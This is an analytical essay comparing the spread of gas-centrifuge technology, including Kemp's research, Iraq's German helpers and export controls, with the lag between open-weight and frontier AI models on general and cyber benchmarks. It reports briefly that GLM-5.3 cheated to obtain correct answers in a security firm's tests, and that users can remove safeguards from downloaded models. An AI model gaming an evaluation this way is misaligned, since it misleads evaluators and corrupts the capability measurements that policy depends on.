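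Seventeen of the twenty countries began with small, simple machines like the one Zippe built in Virginia. Fourteen developed such a machine, without foreign help, to a level suitable for making weapons. Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, counts thirteen in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*. He was summarising Kemp's journal article, so one country may be a borderline case. Where Kemp knows the dates, going from nothing to a design ready for mass production took an average of 25 months, give or take 11.

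The teams were small. Britain's, like the American one at Union Carbide, never had more than 15 technical staff and took about 15 months, with equipment no better than a college machine shop has today. The British team drove its first centrifuges with hi-fi amplifiers. It hired unskilled workers, "milkmen" in Kemp's account, to make the pilot plant's parts on an assembly line. Australia was the slowest of the independent programmes, taking almost six years, but it also had the fewest people.

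Multiplying staff by time gives a rough idea of the work involved.

| Programme | Staff | Time | Person-months, at most | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States and Britain, each | Up to 15 | 15 months | 225 | Design ready for mass production |
| Australia | 3 to 6 | Almost 6 years | 430 | Working cascade |
| Iran, from 1987 | 3, by its own account | 6 years | 216 | No working machine |

Australia seems to have been slow because of how it chose to staff its program. Staffing explains at most part of Iran's slowness, since its three researchers put in about as much work as the whole British team without producing a working centrifuge. They were trying to build the P-1, a much harder machine, from imperfect drawings.

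A simple machine is also cheap. In 1959 the German company DEGUSSA offered a version of the Soviet centrifuge for $235, or about $1,800 in 2012 money. Kemp estimates that 5,000 of them could make 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium a year, so the centrifuges would cost $9 million in 2012 money. Buildings, piping and controls might well cost more than that. His number of machines is about half what Oak Ridge's figures imply because DEGUSSA's model did about 0.9 SWU a year, twice the output of Zippe's. An assembly line of 15 to 30 workers making 20 centrifuges a day would build all 5,000 in a year.

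Kemp told MIT News that the technical barrier slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s. The centrifuge stayed the same while machine tools, computers and published research improved. In his chapter, he gives a later date for developing countries, writing that nearly all of them could get the necessary tools and information by the end of the 1990s. If he is right, export controls might have slowed Pakistan in the 1970s but should have made little difference to Libya in 1999, provided Libya had settled for a simple centrifuge.

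### What "without foreign assistance" means

Almost all the later independent programmes started from Zippe's reports, which the US government released publicly between 1958 and 1960. Some countries had more help. West Germany hired two of the engineers who had returned from Soviet captivity, and Dutch designers learned the basic idea in a long talk with one of them at a conference. The United States gave its technology to Britain in 1960, and later let Israeli students work with its centrifuge experts. Kemp reports all this, yet still uses the British team as a model of what a few engineers can do with no relevant experience.

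So "without assistance" seems to mean that nobody smuggled in parts or sent engineers, not that each country solved the problem afresh. The comparison shows that a competent team can build a simple centrifuge once somebody has published how it works, and Beams's wartime failure suggests that a team may fail when nobody has. The distinction hardly matters to a government deciding on export controls today, because nobody can withdraw the published reports, but it matters a good deal for the history. Secrecy held while the working design existed only in the Soviet Union, and broke down within a few years of the prisoners' release.

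A more serious problem is that half of the twenty were industrial powers, such as Japan, France and Sweden. The chapter doesn't name the six countries that had help, but they presumably include Pakistan, Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea. The controls were meant for these countries, and nobody can observe how they would have done alone. Kemp points out that all of them except North Korea began their own work before any help arrived, and he thinks Pakistan and Iran would almost certainly have succeeded without it. *Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation*, a presentation published by the US Department of Energy, says instead that Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and North Korea could not make centrifuges by themselves, so they looked for foreign suppliers.

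The evidence for either view is thin. Pakistani physicists may have had a rotor spinning in April 1976, which favours Kemp's view. But it is not supported by the case of Libya, whose technicians spent about a decade with a foreign expert and got nothing to work. Comparing countries that had help with those that did not is also biased, because weak programmes are more likely to look for help, which will make help seem useless or harmful.

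### Delay and expense

Kemp supports keeping export controls. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), he thinks they are useful against higher-performance centrifuges and other routes to the bomb, and that they can worsen existing weaknesses in countries like Libya and Iraq. Jenkins also cites the article's concession that controls force a government to develop the centrifuge at home and spend time on the resulting faults. Carlson (2022) goes further and still calls the difficulty of enrichment and reprocessing a major obstacle to the spread of weapons.

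A country with only simple centrifuges needs at least five times as many as one with P-2s, and all of them have to run together. Export controls that keep a country on simple centrifuges therefore make its plant larger and harder to operate, even if they can't prevent it from having one.

The documented delays are modest. Libya revived its programme within about three years of the 1992 UN embargo. Pakistan's early start is perhaps better evidence of how much controls could delay a programme. If Pakistan saved two or three years by ordering before most governments were watching for such orders, controls already in force in 1976 might have delayed it by about that long.

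Buying in secret raises the price, because middlemen take a share at each step. It also leaves a customer who has been sold bad parts unable to go to court or to another supplier, as Iran found with its bellows. For Iran, export controls worked less by stopping shipments than by raising prices and contributing to rotor crashes. Officials tend to miss these effects because they think of a control as either stopping a shipment or letting it through.

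How much export controls hinder buyers depends on who enforces them. Many countries have "catch-all" controls, which forbid the sale of any item, listed or not, if there is reason to believe it is meant for a weapons programme. Kemp's chapter points out that these work only once somebody has discovered the programme. Buyers can also hide behind front companies, and a manufacturer of ordinary pumps may not know that it needs a licence. The UN Security Council did not require all member states to have export controls until 2004, after Libya had given up its weapons programme. The Khan cases therefore show the effect of patchy controls and are a poor guide to what strict ones would do.

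### Getting caught buying

Export controls may have done more good by exposing programmes than by denying them supplies. A government that makes everything itself leaves few traces abroad. The Soviet Union opened its first centrifuge plant in 1957, but the United States did not learn of the Soviet plants until about 34 years later, when Russia told it. China began work on centrifuges in 1961. In the 1970s, American intelligence received a tip that China had used centrifuges to make weapons-grade uranium, but could not confirm it and kept reporting no credible evidence of a plant.

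Buyers were worse at hiding their programmes. Kemp infers from newspaper reports that foreign governments had noticed Iran's programme by January 1991, within six years of its start and more than eleven years before Natanz was exposed. Libya's stayed hidden for about sixteen years, but what American intelligence then knew was disproportionately about its purchases, and very little was about what Libyan engineers were doing. IAEA officials have said that investigators found a secret South African centrifuge programme by following the trail of Gotthard Lerch, one of Khan's suppliers. In Kemp's view, Khan slowed his customers down by giving them a difficult design, and he also exposed them because people were watching him.

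If this argument is right, tighter controls could make programmes harder to detect, because a country that can't buy on the black market may build simple machines at home instead. Kemp thinks this is likely. But the evidence that countries hide their programmes better when they build their own machines comes from only a handful of cases, and the two best-hidden programmes belonged to large, closed states that already had nuclear weapons or soon would. A small country with no foreign suppliers might be easier to watch than China was in the 1960s.

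Detection has also not been enough. Governments used what they knew about Pakistan and Iran to interfere with purchases, and neither programme stopped.

### Iraq's hired experts

Iraq is the best single case for separating these explanations because it worked alone for about a year, then hired some of the most experienced people available. *Iraq's Acquisition of Gas Centrifuge Technology* is an unusually detailed case study of the programme that draws on German trials and interviews with the participants.

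Iraq began in 1987 with a Beams-type machine, an old and inefficient design it had obtained in the United States. By early 1988 the engineers were having trouble making the parts and running the test machines. Carrigan reports that they also had Zippe's published specifications, on which Kemp's argument depends. If so, Iraq spent its first year on a worse design than the one it could have used. Senior Iraqis later said they had known the Beams type was not the best, but wanted the practice.

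Iraq got help through H+H Metalform, a German company half owned by an Iraqi trading firm. H+H made flow-forming machines, which shape metal into thin, precise tubes. Its co-owner Dietrich Hinze brought Walter Busse to Baghdad in the spring of 1988. Busse had managed production of steel-rotor centrifuges for Urenco at the German firm MAN. The Iraqis showed him about 120 drawings, and he and Hinze told them which machines would make the parts and who sold those machines. Busse then recommended a former colleague, Bruno Stemmler, who had run MAN's first separation laboratory and felt underpaid and undervalued there.

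Stemmler flew to Iraq that August with a pile of documents 20 to 30 centimetres thick. It included classified drawings of early Urenco-type centrifuges, one with a single rotor and one with two. When Hinze asked whether this was dangerous, Stemmler replied that the documents were his know-how and he could do what he liked with them.

Stemmler's most immediate contribution was a modest repair that removed a bottleneck. Iraq had a test stand at Rashdiya, north of Baghdad, with a fault in its vacuum system. He could hear the fault as he walked up to the stand, a skill the Iraqis could not have learned from drawings, and he fixed it without much difficulty.

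Other skills were slower to pass on. Stemmler had helped develop a way of coating maraging steel with an even layer of oxide, so that it resists the corrosive uranium gas. He gave the Iraqis enough information to begin, but said that it "takes a long time to develop a feeling for the process", and he expected to spend many months in Iraq experimenting with them. That feeling is tacit knowledge in the strict sense, and Stemmler himself thought the information was not enough without it.

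Brazil had already run into the same problem with rotors. A Brazilian naval facility had owned an H+H flow-forming machine since 1984 and made good rocket parts on it. When Hinze visited in 1987, its staff were trying to make maraging-steel rotors on the same machine but could not keep the walls even enough. They were still trying two or three years later. H+H itself agreed to make about 50 steel rotors for Iraq but could not meet the specifications, which delayed Iraq's programme.

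With German help, Iraq took 29 months to get from Stemmler's first visit to the test it carried out just before the war of January 1991. Kemp found that independent programmes took 25 months on average to go from nothing to a design ready for mass production. So even with classified drawings, hired specialists and plenty of money, Iraq was no faster than a typical team working from published reports. But it was attempting a better machine, and it had been making no progress before the Germans helped. Kemp counts Iraq and South Africa as the only two countries that foreign help clearly sped up, and in both the help came from experienced German engineers, not from Khan.

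Iraq's year of struggling with the Beams machine also helped. Senior Iraqis said that without it, Stemmler's designs "might have looked strange". Iraq could learn from its visitors because, unlike Libya when its crates arrived, it already had engineers who knew what to ask.

Iraq provides little evidence that export controls slowed the spread of centrifuges. H+H sold Iraq's programme a flow-forming machine and related equipment for 6.3 million marks, and trucks delivered them through Turkey at the end of 1989. A German court convicted senior H+H officials in 1994, but for their work on missiles and conventional arms. Prosecutors learned the details of the centrifuge work over the next two years but brought no further charges. Export licensing played no part in the rotor delays, which happened because a willing supplier couldn't do the job.

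Iraq supports Kemp's argument about detection less than he suggests. He writes that the outside world missed Iraq's centrifuge programme until Iraq disclosed it to inspectors in 1991. But German authorities and journalists were already asking Stemmler in 1990 where the test building was. He placed it on the wrong side of Baghdad because his Iraqi drivers had taken him there by a roundabout route. The purchases had exposed the people involved before anyone found the site, and inspectors did not grasp the importance of Rashdiya until 1995.

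The case study concludes that Iraq would probably have had plants producing enough weapons-grade uranium for several bombs a year by the mid-1990s if it had not invaded Kuwait. That would have been seven or eight years after the start, about as long as the American analysts of 1964 would have predicted. This is a counterfactual judgement, though, and Iraq had not yet shown that it could make rotors in quantity or run a cascade.

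### Skill and management

Montgomery argues that aid can widen the gap between having access to a technology and being able to produce with it, when the recipient gives up a simpler project that its own engineers understood for a design suited to someone else's factories. His main example among the centrifuge programmes is Pakistan, which took six years, against an average of two.

Those figures come from Kemp, so the two scholars' agreement is not independent confirmation. The comparison is also between a difficult machine and easy ones, and between a poor country and mostly rich ones. Iraq fits Montgomery's mechanism in reverse. Its foreign help included people who could explain the drawings, and its programme improved.

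The political scientist Jacques Hymans explains the success or failure of nuclear weapons programmes mainly by how they were managed. In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), he compares long case histories of weapons programmes, including those of Iraq and China. He argues that scientists do well when leaders respect their professional independence and badly when leaders rule through favours and threats. In *Botching the Bomb*, an article from the same year, he counted seven countries that had launched dedicated weapons projects before 1970 and ten that had done so since. All seven of the earlier countries had succeeded, but only three of the later ten had. Successful projects launched before 1970 took about seven years on average, and those launched later took about seventeen.

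Since the technology had become easier to get, Hymans thinks the later countries must have been worse at organising the work. But export controls could also explain a slowdown after 1970, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty entered into force that year and supplier governments tightened their rules over the following decades. One unusual country can also shift a three-country average by years. The case histories are more persuasive than the averages because they describe particular bad decisions by managers. However, a historian who already knows that a programme failed will find bad decisions in it, and managers of successful programmes made plenty of them too.

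Iraq is hard to explain with this theory. Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, controlled the centrifuge programme along with missiles and conventional arms, the sort of arrangement that Hymans expects to fail. Yet if the forecast for the mid-1990s is right, the programme was about to succeed. Perhaps the Germans made up for the weaknesses of Iraqi management. Kemp names Libya as a country whose institutions held it back, but Iraq only as a possible example.

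Kemp and Hymans largely agree on the broader point. Kemp told MIT News that the hard part now is knowing how to run a research and development programme. If so, organisational skill has replaced equipment as the scarce resource, and export licences don't cover that skill.

### Kroenig's contrary result

Kroenig (2009), in *Importing the Bomb*, used statistics, whereas the others mostly used cases. He assembled new data on sensitive nuclear transfers and found that countries that received them were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons. He took this as strong support for concentrating on supply. The Wilson Center's *Book Discussion* gives his definition of sensitive assistance as the state-sponsored transfer of technology critical for building nuclear weapons, meaning weapon designs, weapons-grade material, and facilities for making it.

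This contradicts Montgomery and Kemp less than it seems to, because the studies measure different things. Kroenig measures whether a country got the bomb by any route, including plutonium, while Kemp measures how long it took to develop a centrifuge. A complete reprocessing plant or a tested warhead design could help a great deal even if a set of P-1 drawings helps very little. Kroenig also counts only help sponsored by a government. That excludes the clearest example of useful help to a centrifuge programme, the German engineers in Iraq, who acted for themselves. It includes Khan's sales only if Pakistan's government sponsored them, which is still in dispute.

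Kroenig also found that domestic capacity makes a country more likely to build weapons. Kemp would agree with this part, since his main argument is that domestic capacity has been growing almost everywhere.

Only ten countries have ever built nuclear weapons, so the statistical estimates depend on what happened in those ten, however large the data set. Governments also choose whom to give weapons technology to for strategic reasons, and the recipients are mostly countries that want the bomb badly, so some of the apparent effect of assistance may come from that desire. Kaplow points out in *The Changing Face of Nuclear Proliferation* (2024) that most of this research assumes the causes of proliferation were the same in 2010 as in 1945, although the technology has become easier to obtain. Assistance could therefore have a strong average effect over the whole period but a weak one today, which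 is roughly what we would expect from Kemp's history.

*Supply to Deny* raises a different objection, that studies of nuclear assistance neglect its use in strengthening nonproliferation. A country that depends on a foreign supplier risks losing that supply if it seeks weapons. Taiwan and South Korea gave up weapons programmes under pressure, and such pressure has worked mainly on countries whose security depended on a state opposed to proliferation.

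### How much delay the controls can explain

Kemp's figures give a rough upper limit on the delay export controls could have caused. He allows about two years to develop a simple machine and one more to make 5,000 of them, so a production plant takes three years if all goes well. Pakistan took four to seven years to get from the drawings to a plant, and Iran took about eight years of serious work. That is one to four years longer for Pakistan and about five for Iran. Some of that extra time was due to a harder machine, faulty drawings, bad parts and inexperienced staff. A fair guess is that export controls added one or two years in each country, though the figure for Iran could be higher because governments were more alert by the 1990s.

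That estimate covers only controls on parts and materials. The refusal to sell complete plants probably mattered more. If Urenco had been willing to build a plant for any government that could pay, Iran would not have had to wait for Khan, and Libya's lack of experience would have mattered much less. These comparisons don't measure that effect, because they include only countries that had to build their own plants or buy them in secret. Kemp worries that somebody may yet supply a complete plant. North Korea apparently built a whole reactor for Syria, and he thinks it could do the same with a centrifuge plant.

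The comparisons also leave out programmes that failed in secret, which would make centrifuges look harder to build, and attempts that controls discouraged before they began, which would make controls look more effective. They do include countries that stopped by choice. Sweden, Italy and Australia all developed centrifuges but never built a weapon, and export controls cannot explain their restraint because they already had the technology. Kemp attributes it mostly to their ties with countries that oppose proliferation and to a general disapproval of nuclear weapons. He recommends that governments spend more of their effort on the reasons states want the bomb.

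## How fast AI capability spreads: evidence from model evaluations

Investigators needed passports, dust samples and satellite images to date the centrifuge programmes. AI models are easier to date, because developers announce most of them on a known date and outsiders can give an old model and a new one the same test. Analysts can therefore count the lag between two models in days, but their estimates for 2025 and 2026 range from about two to about eight months.

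Most studies of how fast AI capability spreads compare closed models with open-weight models. A closed model stays on its developer's computers, and customers use it over the internet. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Frontier models, meaning the most capable ones at a given time, have nearly always been closed. The studies usually measure how long it takes for an open-weight model to perform as well as the best closed model did at an earlier date.

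### Counting the days

Suppose a company publishes an open-weight model today, and it gets a certain score on a benchmark, which is a standard set of test tasks. An analyst then looks for the first day on which a closed model had scored at least as high:

lag at release = date the open weights appeared − date a closed model first reached that score

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives a recent example. The Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of its Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. The model scored 337 on an index designed for comparing models over time, a level that Claude Fable 5.1, from the American company Anthropic, had reached 64 days earlier.

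The lag keeps growing after a model is released. By 3 December nobody had published a better open-weight model, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. The average lag over every day of the year will therefore be longer than the average over release days, even for the same models.

Raschka gives a lag of 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and 95 days for Kimi K3 in July 2026. Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model, came out on 1 December 2026 and was 175 days behind.

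### The estimates of 2025 and 2026

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines each model's results on many benchmarks into a single capability score. In October 2025 it reported that open-weight models had lagged behind the best models by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023 (90 percent interval 1.1 to 5.3). Individual lags varied widely. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4, from the American company OpenAI, while Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model for several weeks in the summer of 2024. The same analysis for January to May 2026 found an average lag of four months.

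The US government's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), got a longer lag from its own tests. On 1 May 2026 CAISI reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had tested, was about eight months behind. Its method comes from research on school exams, with models as the students and tasks as the questions. If model i has ability θ_i and task j has difficulty δ_j, the chance that the model solves the task is

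p_ij = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_i − δ_j))

A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, giving equal weight to cyber skills, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. DeepSeek V4's estimated ability was close to that of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months before. OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5 had more than ten times DeepSeek V4's odds of solving a given task.

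*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, estimates that leading open-weight models lag the frontier in cyber skills by four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. On a set of 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. AISI also had models attack simulated networks step by step without help. In the main one, a corporate network of about 20 computers, the attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. AISI gives the network result less weight because it had only a few such networks.

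In the US, CAISI tested the same model. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) matches the model's cyber skills to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which is four months older, and its overall ability to that of GPT-5.2, which is six months older. AISI had also matched it to Opus 4.6 on the short tasks. The four-month figure for GLM-5.2 is therefore fairly solid, at least for tasks that don't require a long sequence of steps.

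Later that month the two institutes tested Kimi K3 together, shortly before Moonshot was due to publish its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model reached step 17 of the 32-step attack on average. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the strongest American models averaged 28.5. The institutes did not express this gap in months. Their overall cyber score for Kimi K3 came from a single benchmark of 41 tasks and had a wide margin of error.

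Two other groups have measured cyber skills. Lyptus Research rated models by how long a human takes to do the hardest tasks each model can manage, and found open-weight models 5.7 months behind, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months*. In its newest estimate, Epoch AI puts Z.ai's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind, Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

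| Estimate | Date | What it covers | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability, 2023 to 2025 | 3 |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability, early 2026 | 4 |
| CAISI | May 2026 | General ability, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber skills, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 6 overall, 4 in cyber |
| Barry | October 2026 | Cyber skills, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |
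| Raschka | December 2026 | General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2 at release, 3 a month later |

Cyber skills do not clearly spread faster or slower than other skills. CAISI found GLM-5.2 closer to the frontier in cyber than overall, but Epoch AI found a longer lag in cyber than in general capability. The lag in visual reasoning is similar. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the group's findings, includes a September 2026 test in which models reasoned about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, and open-weight models were about seven months behind.

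### Why the answers differ

Estimates of how far DeepSeek V4 lagged behind the frontier depend heavily on the test. It was about two months behind by the scores its developer chose to publish. AISI estimated that it was five months behind on short cyber tasks, and on the simulated network it scored below a model that was seven months older and had not been at the frontier. CAISI estimated the longest lag, eight months.

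CAISI chose its benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick the ones that made DeepSeek look bad. On a well-known public test of software engineering, DeepSeek V4 scored 74 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 81. On a software test that CAISI built and kept private, they scored 44 and 78. Developers can tune a model for public tests, and the answers can end up in its training data.

Epoch AI thinks the developers of open-weight models probably do more of this tuning, and that its estimate of the gap is therefore too short. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public benchmarks with private ones and found that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Doubling Epoch's four months gives eight, which is CAISI's figure for the same spring. The match may be luck, but it suggests that the two groups disagree less than their headline figures imply.

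Private tests can also err in the other direction, by understating what an open-weight model can do. The people who run them often use copies hosted by outside companies, and a badly hosted copy performs worse than the original. CAISI avoided this by running DeepSeek V4 on servers it rented itself and checking that it could reproduce one of the developer's results.

A benchmark also stops measuring the gap between models once it becomes too easy. On one set of competition mathematics problems, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6 percent and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 99.5 percent, although Mythos Preview was far ahead on harder work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that every benchmark suits a particular era, and that models should not all be judged by one fixed set of benchmarks.

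The measured lag depends on the definition of catching up nearly as much as on the choice of test. Kimi K2.6, published in April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch's index, between GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025 (153.5). Its lag is eight months if catching up means beating an earlier model's score (GPT-5), and five months if nearly matching one is enough (Gemini 3 Pro).

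Epoch is more generous to open-weight models than either. Because the scores are uncertain, it recalculates them many times from random resamples of the data, and counts an open-weight model as level with an older closed one if the open-weight model scores higher in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. Requiring a strictly higher score would raise Epoch's average lag for early 2026 from four months to six. This leniency also explains why Epoch had Llama 3.1 405B level with the frontier in 2024 while Raschka had it 71 days behind.

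Dividing the gap in points by the speed of progress gives another check. In early 2026 the best open-weight model was on average 8 points behind the best closed one. Epoch AI found that the frontier had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024:

8 points ÷ 14 points per year ≈ 0.57 years, or about 7 months

This is close to the stricter count. Six to eight months therefore seems a better estimate for general ability in early 2026 than Epoch's headline figure of four. Raschka's figure of two to three months for Kimi K3.1 Pro may mean the gap has narrowed since then, but nobody has published a result for that model from CAISI's private tests, where DeepSeek V4 fell much further behind.

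Finally, scores depend on how much computing the tester allows. Models read and write text in small pieces called tokens, and testers normally limit how many a model can use. Lyptus found that with two million tokens, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex could handle cyber tasks that take a human 3.1 hours. With ten million, it could handle tasks that take 10.5 hours. In the same data, the length of task that models could manage had been doubling every 5.7 months since 2024. The increase from the larger limit is about 1.8 doublings, so it had the same effect as about ten months of progress. That is longer than any lag in the table, so a comparison between models is fair only if both get the same number of tokens.

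### The price of a fixed level of performance

A capability has not spread far if only a large company can afford to use it. AISI compared costs on tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task. DeepSeek V4, which came out five months later and was about as good on short cyber tasks, cost $0.28, a fall of 98 percent. But GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 against $15.17 for Opus 4.6, a fall of only 60 percent in four months. In an earlier case from Epoch's list, DeepSeek-R1 rivalled OpenAI's o1 in January 2025 at about a thirtieth of the cost.

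These are mostly differences in advertised prices. A closed developer charges what customers will pay, while any company with the hardware can sell access to an open-weight model and undercut other sellers. CAISI set a tougher comparison for DeepSeek V4 by choosing GPT-5.4 mini, a small, cheap American model of similar ability. DeepSeek V4 was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53 percent lower to 41 percent higher. Closed developers were evidently making the same level of performance cheap at about the same time, so the publication of weights explains only part of the fall in price.

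A downloaded model still needs hardware to run on. The strongest open-weight models are very large. Moonshot's Kimi K2, from 2025, already had a trillion parameters (individual weights), and CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on data-centre chips. Most users would have to rent such chips, and the supplier could in principle notice what they were doing. If a model fits on a single consumer graphics card, the kind people buy for video games, users can run it without renting chips from a supplier who might notice.

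Epoch estimated in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier models within a year. That is perhaps several months after the first open-weight model reaches the same level. The estimate is based on general benchmarks and predates the large jump in models' cyber skills in April 2026, so it may not hold for the newest capabilities.

### Two clocks

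All these estimates measure the distance to a moving frontier. A company needs this to know how far ahead of its competitors it is. A government worried about one dangerous capability instead needs to know how much time passes between the first model with that capability and the first one that anyone can download.

How soon a given capability becomes public matters more than how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. If open-weight models always stay six months behind, the leaders keep their lead, but everything the best closed model could do in January is public by July. AISI points out that a developer cannot withdraw an open-weight model once people have copied it, and that users can remove its safeguards.

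Exploit development is a useful capability for measuring how fast AI capability spreads, because several groups have scored models on it. An exploit is code that uses a flaw in a program to attack it. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from commercial release, according to Chmura (2026), in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*. Anthropic describes it as the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, which combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks, also judges it a major advance in this skill, so this section measures the spread of exploit development from 7 April.

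ExploitBench, a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, scores how far a model gets in exploiting each of 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser. In CAISI's tests, Mythos Preview scored 57 percent. GLM-5.2, published ten weeks after the clock started, scored 21 percent. Kimi K3, whose weights were due in late July, scored 32 percent but never reached the highest milestone, full control of the program. The strongest closed models reached it on 20 of the 41 flaws on average. So after almost sixteen weeks, no open-weight model had matched Mythos Preview.

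Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August and held back the weights for about two weeks. According to Z.ai's own figures, reported in Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), GLM-5.3 trailed only Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitBench among the models Z.ai tested. It beat both on CyberGym, a benchmark for finding known flaws, scoring 84.5 percent. At the end of September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues wrote for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that models with abilities like those of Mythos Preview "have now arrived". The gap between Mythos Preview and the end of August, when GLM-5.3's weights were due, was a little under five months.

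Each piece of this evidence has a weakness. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and had argued for restricting such models, so it had an interest in the finding. Z.ai's ExploitBench figure is hard to compare with CAISI's because, according to the developer's notes on *GLM-5.3*, it credits the model with everything it achieved in any of three revisions. The security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 had cheated to get some correct answers in the company's tests (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). Z.ai had restricted the model's internet access during ExploitBench to prevent such cheating.

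Epoch's cyber index suggests a longer wait. If GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind when its weights came out, it matched the frontier of about February 2026, two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In that case, the wait for open weights that match Mythos Preview was not over in September. The two findings can both be right if GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits but succeeds less often than Mythos Preview did. There is too little data for a firm estimate, but the evidence fits a lag of about five months for the capability in some form, and longer for the same reliability.

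Whether a capability has spread can depend on the threshold for success. Kimi K3 finished the whole 32-step network attack in one attempt out of ten, while the two best closed models had managed six and seven. That capability spread in July if a single success counts, but not if the standard is success in most attempts. One success in ten may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying, though the simulated network had no defenders, and real defenders might notice the failed attempts.

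### Unreleased models and deliberate publication

Both lags are measured from when the public learns of a model, but its developer has had it for longer, so the estimates are too short. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and Epoch leaves out any model without enough public results. Analysts made the same error with North Korea's centrifuges when they learned late that a programme had begun. If Anthropic had a working version of Mythos Preview two months before announcing it, the five-month lag for exploit development would be seven months.

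For people defending computer systems, however, the shorter figure is the useful one, because their head start began when they got access to the model, not when Anthropic first had it. Anthropic gave selected defenders access to Mythos Preview when it announced the model, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software.

These estimates can also miss capable followers. In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark as a closed model. It scored 155.1 on Epoch's index, almost the same as Claude Opus 4.6, which was two months older. Meta had caught up in two months, but the open-weight lag didn't change because Muse Spark was closed. The lag therefore overstates how long a capability takes to reach another large developer, and it doesn't measure how long one takes to reach governments that train models in secret.

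The open-weight lag also depends on when developers decide to publish. The developers of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 released the weights themselves, so nobody had to steal them. Z.ai gave selected security partners early access to GLM-5.3 and chose when to release it to everyone else. According to Baptista and Chen, the company argued that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced defensive tools, and that a few closed-model companies should not control them.

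A handful of companies decide whether to release the weights of their most capable models, and they can change their minds. Meta released the weights of Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 but kept Muse Spark closed in 2026. On 3 December 2026, the best Chinese open-weight model was 93 days behind the frontier, and the best American one was 177 days behind. If Chinese companies had not released their weights, the measured lag for open-weight models that day would have been almost twice as long, even though the Chinese models would have been just as capable.

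## Can the centrifuge timescale serve as a baseline for AI?

With Khan's drawings, Pakistan took four to seven years to build a production plant, and Iran took twenty. In early 2026, by the stricter counts, the best AI models that anyone could download were six to eight months behind the best closed ones. Together these figures suggest an argument:

1. Centrifuges took years, and sometimes decades, to spread, even after the designs had leaked.
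2. Materials, machining and procurement set that pace.
3. A trained AI model meets few such obstacles.
4. AI capability therefore spreads much faster.
5. An arrangement that shares the benefits of AI but withholds a dangerous capability will therefore work only for a short time.

The conclusion is probably right, but some steps in the argument need correcting. Problems with skill and management slowed the spread of centrifuges at least as much as problems with materials did. Training an AI model also involves many obstacles, though running one involves few.

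Writers on AI have drawn heavily on nuclear history, but seldom on the spread of centrifuge technology. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. They deal with the early years of a new technology, strategy between rival powers, international institutions and domestic safety rules. Montgomery comes closer to the argument above, because his essay covers both the Khan network and emerging technologies, including AI. But he asks whether AI will help more countries get the bomb, not how fast AI itself spreads. He does not use the network's timescale as a baseline for AI, and Hatz describes no work that does.

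Critics of the nuclear analogy say the two technologies are too different because AI has uses throughout the economy, private companies lead its development, and software is hard to monitor. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful without close similarity, since we learn something by discovering that a nuclear policy would fail for AI. The centrifuge record could be useful in this way, as a contrast rather than a forecast, but it is small. Khan supplied all his customers with versions of the same machines, so their histories amount to fewer than four independent cases.

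### Which timescale to compare

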